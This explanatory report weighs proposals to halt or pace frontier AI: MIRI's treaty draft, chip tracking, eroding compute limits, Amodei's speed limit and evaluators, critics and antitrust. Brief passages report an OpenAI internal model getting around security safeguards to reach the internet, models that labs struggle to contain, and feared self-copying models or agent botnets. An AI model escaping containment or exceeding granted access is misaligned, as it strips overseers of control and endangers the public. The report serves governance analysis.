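Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors that go into AI chips, and probably only two or three of its plants can run the process used to make most of them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print such processors, and two or three companies dominate the high-speed memory. These are MIRI's 2025 figures. China's domestic supply chain is still small but already produces some notable AI chips.

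Most AI computing power is in relatively few large data centers, and most AI chips are in the United States. But Barnett notes that the number of chips in smaller countries is growing fast. Even if inspectors monitored 99 percent of the world's chips, the other 1 percent might be enough for a forbidden training run.

### From the chip factory to the data center

| Step | What inspectors check | Who checks | Available today | Still missing |
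|---|---|---|---|---|
| Track new chips | Factory output, sales, installation | Inspectors from the treaty's technical body | Few suppliers, sales records, export controls | Agreed inspection methods and a precise definition of an AI chip |
| Gather existing clusters | Where chips are and how many | National authorities, with foreign inspectors watching | Satellite images, power data, purchase records | A dependable way to find small or hidden clusters |
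| Monitor use | Whether chips train new models or run old ones | Inspectors on site | Cameras, power and network measurements | Tamper-proof monitoring inside the chip |
| Inspect suspected sites | Undeclared chips or training | Teams that both countries approve | Satellites, whistleblowers, intelligence services | Assured access to military sites |
| Respond to violations | Evidence from the other steps | Member states | Sanctions, cyberattacks, military force | An agreed standard of proof |

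Under MIRI's draft, monitoring begins at the factories that make processors and memory and follows each chip through testing, sale and installation. A factory that inspectors cannot monitor must stop making AI chips. Members can usually buy chips from one another, but any sale of chipmaking equipment needs American and Chinese consent, because a chip lasts a few years while a factory keeps producing more. The draft also allows, but doesn't require, the two countries to cap yearly chip production, which would limit how much computing power builds up during a halt.

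Barnett expects tracking new chips to be considerably easier than finding those already sold. Governments would start with compulsory declarations and purchase records. Large sites are hard to hide because they use so much power. An H100 chip uses about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling. MIRI thinks intelligence services could probably find a site with about 10,000 chips. It is unsure about sites with 1,000 and expects difficulty finding those with fewer than 100.

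| Cluster size, in H100s | Time to reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP | When MIRI expects authorities to have registered such clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 32 years | Never |

The draft gives governments 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s, but by MIRI's estimates they would miss the deadline for the smallest ones. That may not matter much, because clusters that small train slowly. Smuggled chips are a bigger problem. MIRI estimates that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. To reassure the United States, China would have to show that it had found nearly all of them, without the sales records that normally make this possible.

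Owners would keep their chips. Large data centers could stay where they are, while people with small clusters would move them to a monitored site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

### Monitoring what the chips do

People could keep using existing models, so inspectors would have to distinguish a data center that is running an old model from one that is training a new one. With 2025 methods, chips exchange far more data when training a model than when running one, so slow connections between chips would obstruct training but still allow existing models to run. This restriction may not work for much longer. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which Google DeepMind trained large models across distant sites with about a hundredth of the bandwidth previously needed.

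Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a "compute pause button", a system that would let governments stop training runs above a set size. It combines chip registries, identity checks on cloud customers and production quotas with limits built into the hardware. The quickest hardware option is offline licensing. Each license allows a chip a limited number of operations, after which the chip slows down or stops until a regulator issues a new one. This works without an internet connection, and manufacturers could add it to existing chips through a software update after less than a year of research. But a well-funded owner could tamper with the update or forge a license.

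More secure versions will take longer. One would seal each chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that counts operations and enforces the limit. This design needs several years of research. Another, called model locking, would encrypt a finished model so that it runs only on approved hardware. It is one to five years away and would not stop the original developer from misusing the model. A cap on each chip also does little to limit a large training run divided among many chips, unless inspectors can link the pieces.

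For now, a pause would rely mainly on inspectors in data centers. MIRI accepts an estimate that chip monitoring able to resist covert cheating by a state would take two to five years, and hopes that refitting chips already under supervision would take one or two. In the meantime, owners would have to switch off any chips that inspectors could not monitor well enough, which might interrupt services that many people use. The draft allows foreign inspectors less access to sensitive sites such as military data centers. Governments would probably insist on this, but a secret project would be most likely at such a site.

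### Inspecting suspected sites

If evidence from satellites, spies or informants suggests there is an undeclared site, a member can request a "challenge inspection". The host country must open the site within 24 hours, and until then foreign officials can search people and vehicles leaving it. Each country has to accept up to 20 of these inspections a year.

The voting rule weakens inspections because, like the treaty council's other decisions, they need both American and Chinese consent. Either country could therefore block an inspection of its own territory. A refusal would be suspicious, and MIRI's draft lets both countries run their own intelligence efforts alongside the treaty's, but neither would give inspectors access to the site.

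Whistleblowers could expose some secret projects that other checks miss, since such a project would need many staff, some of whom might fear what they were building. Members would have to protect whistleblowers from retaliation, ignore their confidentiality agreements and offer them asylum. An engineer in a police state may still consider it too risky to come forward.

### How a fixed compute limit loses force

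Developers gradually find ways to get more capability from the same amount of compute. Suppose training a model with a particular dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, roughly the scale the largest runs have now passed, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). If the compute needed for that ability falls by a factor of r each year, it reaches 10²⁴ FLOP after log 100 ÷ log r years. If r is 3, that takes 4.2 years.

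The threefold estimate is older and is based on models from 2012 to 2023. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Basis | Years until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough | Years until 10²² FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Low end of Epoch AI's range | 6.6 | 13.3 |
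| 3-fold | Estimate from 2012–2023 models | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 50-fold | High end of Epoch AI's range | 1.2 | 2.4 |

The last two columns use the thresholds in MIRI's draft. If the compute needed to train a given model falls tenfold a year, a model that only the largest companies can train today would be legal to train under supervision after two years and without telling anyone after four.

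The rate is so uncertain because companies rarely disclose how much compute they use, and test scores soon stop being comparable. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds 16-fold to 60-fold yearly gains among models from 2023 to 2025. More recent data also suggest an acceleration. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines OpenAI's figures on loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Larger training runs also reduce loss, so the figures do not directly give r, but they give reason to doubt that r is still only 3.

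A compute limit might also slow these gains. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 percent of the estimated efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations that help more as training runs get larger. If most new ideas are like that, developers confined to small runs would benefit less from them. The paper extrapolates from small experiments to runs about 100,000 times larger, so its evidence is suggestive at best. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) argues that the effect is probably small, given how AI companies are likely to measure their own progress.

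Regulators could keep lowering the limit. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest doing so whenever a model reaches a known level of performance with less compute than before. But regulators would also have to reduce the size of cluster that people may own without supervision. If that size fell tenfold a year, a single H100 would exceed MIRI's cluster limit after two years.

Another option, which Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI proposes as a shared safety measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), is to limit loss instead of compute. A loss limit would not erode in the same way, because it applies to the model rather than to the compute used to train it. However, Kaplan points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss does not reflect what models learn from reinforcement learning, such as how to write code and solve science problems. Inspectors would also need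 access to each model and a set of test texts that no developer had trained on.

### Restricting research

MIRI would therefore restrict research. Its draft covers research on better methods for training general-purpose models, ways to spread training across scattered chips, better ways to make AI chips, and more efficient chip designs. Governments would monitor some of this work and ban the rest. Nobody could fund, publish or teach the banned part. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or climate modeling, would remain legal.

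To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organizations. MIRI estimates that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. Governments could track a group that size, but they would have much more trouble tracking the roughly 70,000 people who attend the main AI conferences, or a few people working on an entirely new approach with ordinary computers. Barnett notes that watching human researchers achieves far less if AI systems can do the research.

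The limits of AI research are also hard to define. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better model design reduced it by a factor of 3.7. If frontier models follow the same pattern, a ban that covered only new algorithms would miss most of the progress. MIRI's definition of frontier methods includes collecting and generating data, but a search company or a hospital project might do similar work for harmless reasons.

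The objection from scientific freedom is that officials would decide which ideas people may publish or teach, based on a vague test of whether the work would "materially advance" superintelligence. Cautious researchers would avoid related subjects. Some safety research could suffer, because understanding how a model works can also show how to build a better one. It is unclear whether US courts would uphold such a law. US law treats some nuclear information as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even in private, but the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether that violates free speech. The government dropped the 1979 case that might have settled the question.

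MIRI wants the restrictions to be as narrow as possible. The objection is strongest against punishing individuals for what they publish and weaker against stopping large companies from spending billions on the same work. Company spending probably matters more to the rate of progress. The restrictions could also help even if they were imperfect. If they slowed efficiency gains from tenfold to threefold a year, the limit in the example would last 4.2 years instead of two.

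### The Closing Window

Governments that do not want a halt today might want one later. In *The Closing Window*, published in August 2026, Peter Barnett of MIRI asks whether they could still impose it. Barnett describes 15 ways they could lose that ability, in four groups: governments lose track of hardware, compute limits stop working, someone builds a catastrophically dangerous model, or political obstacles prevent a halt.

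A government that rejects foreign inspections can later accept them, and AI companies can lose political influence. But Barnett thinks it would be difficult to recover chips that had spread too widely, and almost impossible to undo algorithmic progress or the creation of a dangerous model.

A finished model needs few chips to run and is hard to destroy. The largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and normal training leaves many copies on different machines. No developer can currently prove that it has deleted them all. If the model could copy itself from server to server, stopping it might be even harder. Barnett cites a RAND report that considers shutting down the internet or using high-altitude electromagnetic pulses, and warns that even these might fail.

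Barnett gives no date for the window to close. He argues that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, because developers do not know what a model will be able to do until they have trained it. So he recommends measures that governments could take now at fairly low cost:

- require new AI chips to report their location
- encourage small buyers to rent computing power instead of owning chips
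- keep chipmaking equipment in a few countries
- make companies report capabilities and serious incidents
- exchange information with China about data centers and AI capabilities

None of this would stop AI development, so even someone who opposes a ban could support it as insurance.

Barnett assumes that training will continue to need a lot of compute, that the United States and China will remain the main AI powers, and that existing models are not yet catastrophically dangerous. The last assumption is the most doubtful, because he counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can substantially help to develop one that directly causes catastrophic harm. METR has found that AI already speeds up AI research, which suggests that some models may meet that test. If they do, part of the window has already closed.

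The lack of a visible point of no return is also a weaker argument for drastic action than for modest precautions. It would have supported an immediate halt just as well five years ago, and could do so again in five years. A register of large chip clusters, by contrast, is useful whether the point of no return comes next year or in 2040.

### Enforcement against countries that refuse

MIRI's draft would normally stop countries outside the agreement from buying AI chips, but they could still rent computing power in monitored data centers. If an outside country tried to build superintelligence, members would first respond with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, the draft authorizes "protective actions", including cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centers.

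A country that takes such action must publish its reasons, say what would make it stop and limit harm to civilians. It may not annex territory or try to change the government. Except in emergencies, milder measures must come first. But a single member can decide to act, and the council reviews the action only afterward.

A strike could start a war. Members promise not to retaliate against a justified strike, but the country under attack has made no such promise and may have nuclear weapons. The evidence could also be wrong because, from the outside, a data center training a forbidden model looks much like one running a permitted model. The draft appeals to the right of self-defense in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to armed attacks, and many governments would not accept that training a model is an armed attack.

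MIRI answers that a clear threat makes violations less likely, and that leaders who understood the danger would use force whatever a treaty said. That is plausible for a project close to superintelligence, but a strike on one that would have failed anyway risks war for nothing, and nobody can reliably tell the two apart. Denying chips to countries outside the treaty is a better answer, because most countries could not get far enough to provoke an attack as long as a few companies in member states control the supply.

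That doesn't help if the United States or China is the violator. Each can veto the council's decisions, and neither could bomb the other without risking nuclear war. Barnett expects that leaders worried enough to stop their own AI programs would also be worried enough to enforce the rules. Their successors might be less worried if the halt had prevented any visible disaster for decades.

### How a halt could end

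An agreement needs a way to end once it has achieved its purpose. Finke surveyed comparable treaties on weapons and the environment and found none that defines success. Their provisions for ending mostly cover members that want to leave early. Finke therefore grades several possible conditions for relaxing a compute limit.

| Condition for relaxing the limit | Reflects the real risk | Easy to verify | Preserves national sovereignty | Main problem |
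|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | Developers prepare to rush ahead |
| A member withdraws, citing extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Others may dispute the reason |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Weak models' record says little about stronger ones |
| A single global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | The project could become very powerful |
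| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Nobody agrees on how much is enough |

Finke gives the most weight to whether a condition reflects the real risk, which favors conditions based on progress in safety. Such progress is difficult to turn into a test. A treaty could require a capable model to withstand expert attempts to make it produce harmful output, but whether it passes depends on who makes the attempts and how long they spend. In one trial, testers spent about 3,000 hours on a system and none defeated it on all ten test cases. When its developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days.

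The parties could also leave the decision to a council of experts, but governments might disagree with the experts about how to weigh, say, mass unemployment against the risk of rogue AI, and would be reluctant to let outsiders decide. Finke would put off the choice. The limit would last five years, during which a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing it. Governments would then accept the conditions, extend the limit by two years or let it end. A member could leave with four months' notice if extraordinary events required it.

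Finke's four-month notice period matches the shortest time it has taken to build a frontier data center so far. If a country outside the agreement started building one, members could leave in time to stay ahead of it. MIRI's draft requires 12 months' notice, and a country that leaves must first surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. A government determined to leave would probably ignore that rule. Finke's shorter notice is easier to obey but gives the other members little time to respond.

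The two plans also treat deadlock differently. In Finke's, the limit expires unless governments agree to extend it, so a government that wants to resume development only has to refuse. MIRI's agreement has no end date, and both the United States and China must approve any relaxation, so either could prolong the halt indefinitely. MIRI's rule is safer if the main danger is resuming too soon, but a government may not sign if it expects never to be released from the agreement.

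A known expiry date is also dangerous because companies that expect the limit to end will build data centers and plan large training runs in advance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts growth in the compute used for the largest runs at about fivefold a year. If companies kept adding capacity at that pace throughout a five-year limit, they could start a run about 3,000 times larger on the day it ended, not counting any gains in efficiency.

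Finke recognizes that the agreement might have to restrict such preparations, and would raise the limit gradually instead of removing it at once. If the limit rose tenfold every six months, for example, developers could not use all the extra capacity until 18 months after the first increase, and inspectors could test each new generation of models before allowing the next.

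## Slowing frontier development without halting it

Supporters of pacing want companies to keep building more capable models, but no faster than researchers can learn to make each generation safe. They share many of the fears behind a ban, especially about AI that improves itself. Unlike most supporters of a ban, they think an extra year or two of work could remove much of the danger. They also think researchers need today's models, and probably stronger ones, to do that work.

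### Companies' own danger thresholds

The first attempts at pacing were voluntary. Twelve companies have published frontier safety frameworks, most of them after an AI summit in Seoul in 2024. In principle, a framework is a set of if-then rules. For example, if a model could substantially help someone make a biological weapon, the company must have filters that block dangerous requests and security that stops thieves from copying the model. If those safeguards aren't ready, it must pause training or release until they are.

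Few frameworks are that firm. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all twelve against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. The standard was demanding for such a young industry, but a company that matched the best existing score on each criterion would have reached 54 percent.

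Company policies are often weakest on the decision to pause development. Most use phrases such as "may consider", and it is unclear who makes the final decision. All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept. Several measure risk relative to their competitors, so their standards could fall together. Stelling and colleagues graded written policies, and companies' practices may be better or worse.

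Companies can also rewrite their promises. Stelling and colleagues found that some revisions had weakened commitments without a clear justification. In April 2025, OpenAI gave itself the option to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's original 2023 policy promised to pause training if safety measures fell behind, but in February 2026 the company dropped its promise to pause regardless of what rivals did. Some freedom to revise is useful because early thresholds may measure the wrong thing, but each company decides for itself whether to revise, usually when stopping would hurt it most.

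Anthropic has reached one of its thresholds. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in autumn 2026 the company said AI was dramatically speeding up its research, by the company's own definition. Anthropic didn't stop developing models, but within weeks it announced a delay to the next one.

### The employees' statement

In the July statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), employees of frontier AI companies write that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then outrun people's ability to understand or control them. Because no company or country wants to slow down alone, the signers ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

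The statement's signers want the world to have "the option to buy time", which it currently lacks, but they do not ask anyone to slow down now. The statement's website lists 1,171 signers, while Platformer counts nearly 1,400. The signers include the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines, and several of Anthropic's founders.

Asking only for the option to slow down made the statement easier to sign. An employee who thinks a slowdown would be premature can still want the means to carry one out. But the signers don't specify what would trigger a slowdown or who would order it. John Schulman of Thinking Machines commented on the website that he would like labs to start designing coordination mechanisms before the government gets involved. Starting early would save time but could put the labs in legal trouble.

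### Why Amodei changed his mind

Dario Amodei signed the statement and then went further in an essay on 12 September. He thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense, because models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way. He compares studying those models' alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models show how alignment fails, so researchers could make use of extra time.

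He gives two reasons for wanting that time now. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it increasingly helps build its successors. The second is the Hugging Face attack, which he took as a warning to the whole industry because milder incidents had occurred at other companies, including his own. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents that is more capable but no better aligned could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

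The evidence for the first reason is good. METR's measurements of Anthropic's models and OpenAI's figures on pretraining loss both show a recent acceleration. The botnet forecast is much less certain, because it depends on how quickly hacking ability grows and how well defenders use the same tools.

Amodei's plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company agrees to host them on an ongoing basis.
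2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China, and take the difficulty of verification seriously.

The first step makes it possible to check the other two. Evaluators would have offices, badges and company laptops. They would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models.

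### From the three steps to a proposed law

On 30 November Amodei proposed five principles for federal legislation. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarizes what each would require and notes that they would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Anthropic has begun to follow them voluntarily, though it describes its measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic has done |
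|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclosure of serious incidents | Published a redacted risk report in August |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by government or licensed outsiders, with power to block release and internal training | Agreed in October to outside assessment by METR |
| Embedded evaluators | Employee-like access for outsiders | Given such access to METR, SecureBio and Accenture |
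| Speed limit on recursive self-improvement | A wait before a significantly more capable model helps to improve the next one | Adopted a 14-day wait |
| Pacing the frontier | No training or deployment past set capability thresholds without matching safety and security | Delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, and paused general release of new frontier models |

The last principle would turn the companies' if-then promises into law. If someone else set the thresholds, the companies could no longer rewrite one when they reached it. According to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Amodei suggests that Congress could authorize a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to decide when a pause in training is warranted.

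Johnson also reports that Amodei considered a different method, limiting the computing power companies may use for AI research, which officials could measure more easily. But such a limit slows careful and careless companies equally. Amodei prefers to require safeguards before training, because companies can then move sooner by finishing their safeguards sooner.

Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff from teams that build its models to alignment, security and safeguards, and is moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company used the delay to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Training is due to start in January, but Amodei says he will postpone it again if he isn't satisfied with progress on safety.

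### How a speed limit on self-improvement would work

Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days. During that time a company could use its new model for safety and security work but not to make future models more capable. Anthropic's own version lasts 14 days and applies to any model that "advances the frontier".

A wait of w days costs a developer less than w days of progress, because its researchers go on working with the previous model. Suppose the new model would make research g times as fast as the old one. In w days, the old model helps researchers achieve what the new one would have helped them achieve in w ÷ g days. The time lost is therefore

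w × (1 − 1/g)

| How much faster the new model makes research | Lost in a 14-day wait | Lost in a 60-day wait | Lost in a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.3 days | 5.5 days | 8.2 days |
| 1.5 times | 4.7 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10 times | 12.6 days | 54 days | 81 days |

The rule slows research little while AI contributes little to it, and more as self-improvement takes hold. It also limits how fast runaway self-improvement can go. If every model must wait before it helps build the next, a company can go through at most 26 generations in a year with a 14-day wait, or 4 with a 90-day wait. A 14-day wait would do little to slow development at its present speed and would still permit a very fast takeoff. According to The Straits Times, Amodei responds that even a limited delay prevents a new model from immediately starting work on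 its successor, and that Anthropic may lengthen the wait.

If the law makes only "significantly" more capable models wait, a company could avoid the wait by making a series of small improvements. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that waited, instead of with its immediate predecessor. The exception for safety work is harder to police, because finding out why a model fails at a task can also show how to make it succeed. Only evaluators embedded in the company could check what the new model was working on.

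Regulators would also need a measure of capability. Amodei credits OpenAI with proposing perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the model's loss. A perplexity of 10 means the model's uncertainty about the next piece of text is equivalent to 10 equally likely options. A 0.1 drop in loss lowers perplexity by about 10 percent. A law could start the waiting period whenever perplexity on a secret set of texts had dropped by a stated amount. Perplexity would miss much of what models learn from reinforcement learning, so the law would need a second trigger based on tasks, such as how much a model speeds up a set of research projects.

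### Why Amodei still rejects a pause

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

His argument for extra time partly supports a pause. If researchers can learn so much about alignment from current models, they could study those models while nobody trains new ones. The China objection doesn't clearly favor pacing over a pause, since a given lead allows the same total delay under both. Pacing does let researchers test their methods on somewhat stronger models before those models become dangerous. But a full stop is easier to verify, because inspectors only have to determine whether a company is training a model, not whether it is training slowly enough.

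The choice between Amodei's approach and a halt therefore depends on how much the next models will differ from current ones. His approach is better if alignment problems grow gradually and researchers can learn from each generation how to handle the next, but a halt is safer if a dangerous ability could appear suddenly from one generation to the next.

### The other chief executives

The leaders of three rival companies endorsed Amodei's September essay within nine hours. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that Elon Musk of SpaceXAI wrote "Dario is right" and that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to pace frontier development. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

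OpenAI has since done the most of the three. It committed to embedded evaluators. In September it also delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Anthropic, by contrast, says no incident prompted its own delay.

On 30 November, a few hours after Amodei's second essay, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They propose limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman said the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures and human capabilities grew, according to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is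 Progressing Too Fast*.

The education technologist Stephen Downes thinks a limit that rises with evidence amounts to no limit at all (Downes, 2026, in *People must remain in control of the future*). He is right if OpenAI decides when its own safeguards are good enough. If an independent body could refuse to raise it, the limit would be real, and much like the conditional bans some campaigners want.

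There is less evidence of a slowdown at Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI. Hassabis had earlier proposed an industry-funded standards body, modeled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers, to develop tests for frontier models. But Constantin reports that the day before Amodei's November essay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini model. Musk had suggested that competitors take a week or two to review one another's new models. Press accounts at the end of November described delays at Anthropic and OpenAI but none at Google DeepMind or SpaceXAI.

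Other executives oppose a coordinated slowdown. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argues that labs already have an incentive to train their models safely because they face "significant liability" for harm. Nvidia's Jensen Huang says market forces are enough (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*). Liability gives companies a reason to be careful, but it applies after the harm is done, and no company could pay for a catastrophe of the size Amodei describes. Microsoft's Satya Nadella welcomes deliberate pacing but does not want a handful of companies to control it.

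Some of the strongest pressure to slow down comes from inside the labs. On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. Both companies have had trouble containing or controlling models in internal tests. Some staff think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases.

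Employees have also discussed keeping future frontier models for internal use only. That would protect the public from misuse, but the models could still attack other systems from inside the company or speed up the next round of AI research. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. If these employees are right, rules on training and internal use matter more than a delay before release.

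### Critics who think pacing is too weak

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, supports much of Amodei's proposed law. He agrees that a federal law should leave states free to go further and should not weaken companies' existing liability for harm. But he objects to the strategy behind the proposal. Anthropic says it is running a "race to the top", in which a leading company adopts good safety practices and others copy them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic's best practices are still "woefully inadequate" and that its drive to stay in front pushes everyone toward superintelligence faster. He also complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that good practice can make the risks small.

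Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field, but he argues that a leading company has more influence. In recruitment, he says, companies often become interested in a safety practice when candidates who turned them down say they chose Anthropic because of it. This is plausible for practices that are cheap to copy, but the effect is much weaker for something expensive, such as postponing a model by six months. Amodei also admits that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. Mowshowitz is therefore more convincing on whether Anthropic needs to be first.

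Other critics in the safety community go further. More than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading in November, demanding a ban on recursive self-improvement. Days earlier, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026).

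The six-week delay from Anthropic's measures is much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei wants. He rightly calls six weeks "very substantial" when the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But he wants a law because a single company can't provide the delay he thinks the world needs.

### Critics who distrust companies that ask for rules

Dave Karpf, who studies political communication at George Washington University, believes Amodei is sincere but doesn't want him setting the pace. He argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, which was preparing to go public when the first essay appeared. In his view, Amodei wants the government to require everyone to carry out the tests and audits that Anthropic already does.

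Karpf's best argument concerns the embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks accept supervisors because the government requires them to. An evaluator who depends on the company's permission has little power over it. Pay is another problem, because if evaluators earn a fifth of what the employees beside them earn, many will apply for jobs at the company. If the company's funders match those salaries, the evaluators are hardly independent. Karpf compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

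Karpf overstates Amodei's faith in self-regulation. Amodei had already asked governments in September to require evaluators at every frontier company, and in November he said that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). METR has also published unwelcome facts about Anthropic, including its finding on how much AI speeds up the company's progress. Still, Karpf's criticism applies fully until Congress acts, because Anthropic can end the present arrangement. A law could address most of it by funding evaluators through an industry-wide levy, letting a regulator assign them, and making them wait before they take a job at a company they inspected.

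David Sacks, an investor and former Trump official, is more suspicious of the companies' motives. On the night of the endorsements, he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that refusing would show that pacing was "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt by established companies to get rules that keep competitors out.

Anthropic has since met part of the challenge. It delayed training and held back models it could have sold, and its shares still rose about 8 percent in early trading that day. One morning's share price is weak evidence about the long-run cost, but it does count against the claim that no company can afford to slow down alone. But unilateral restraint has a more basic limit. If Anthropic stops for six weeks and its rivals do not, its own models may be safer, but the frontier advances almost as fast as before.

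Whether the charge of regulatory capture is fair also depends on the details of the rules. Because Amodei's law would apply only near the frontier, most startups would face no new costs. A challenger would become subject to the full requirements just as it began to threaten the leaders, though its models would also become dangerous at that point. The rules would favor established companies more if officials let those companies write the tests, or if even small companies needed a large staff to comply.

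### The antitrust obstacle

American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to delay better products can break this rule even if nobody discusses prices. Good intentions are a poor defense, as an engineering association found in 1978 when the Supreme Court rejected its argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. An AI company may decide on its own to slow down, but agreeing with competitors to do so is legally risky.

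Four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September. They say the companies made an illegal agreement when their leaders endorsed Amodei's essay, and that slower progress gives customers less for their money. They also point to the employees' July statement as an early sign of coordination. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026) or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026).

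The plaintiffs will have to show that the executives agreed on something. Public statements that development should be slower are not obviously promises, and the companies have behaved differently since. But an effective pacing agreement would include shared thresholds and waiting periods, which would make the plaintiffs' case much stronger. Even a failed lawsuit can discourage companies from negotiating such an agreement.

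Amodei anticipated the problem in September and asked the US government to mediate talks between the labs "or at least enable" them. AI companies have since asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption to cover a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration has reason to be wary, because a broad exemption would let the largest companies limit competition in the name of safety and decide for themselves what limits safety requires.

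A narrower exemption could cover only safety standards and limits on self-improvement, with officials present and the terms made public. The companies still could not discuss prices, customers or ordinary products. Congress could also set the pace itself. The companies would then need no exemption, because obeying the same law is not an agreement between competitors.

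## Licensing, audits and government power to block a model

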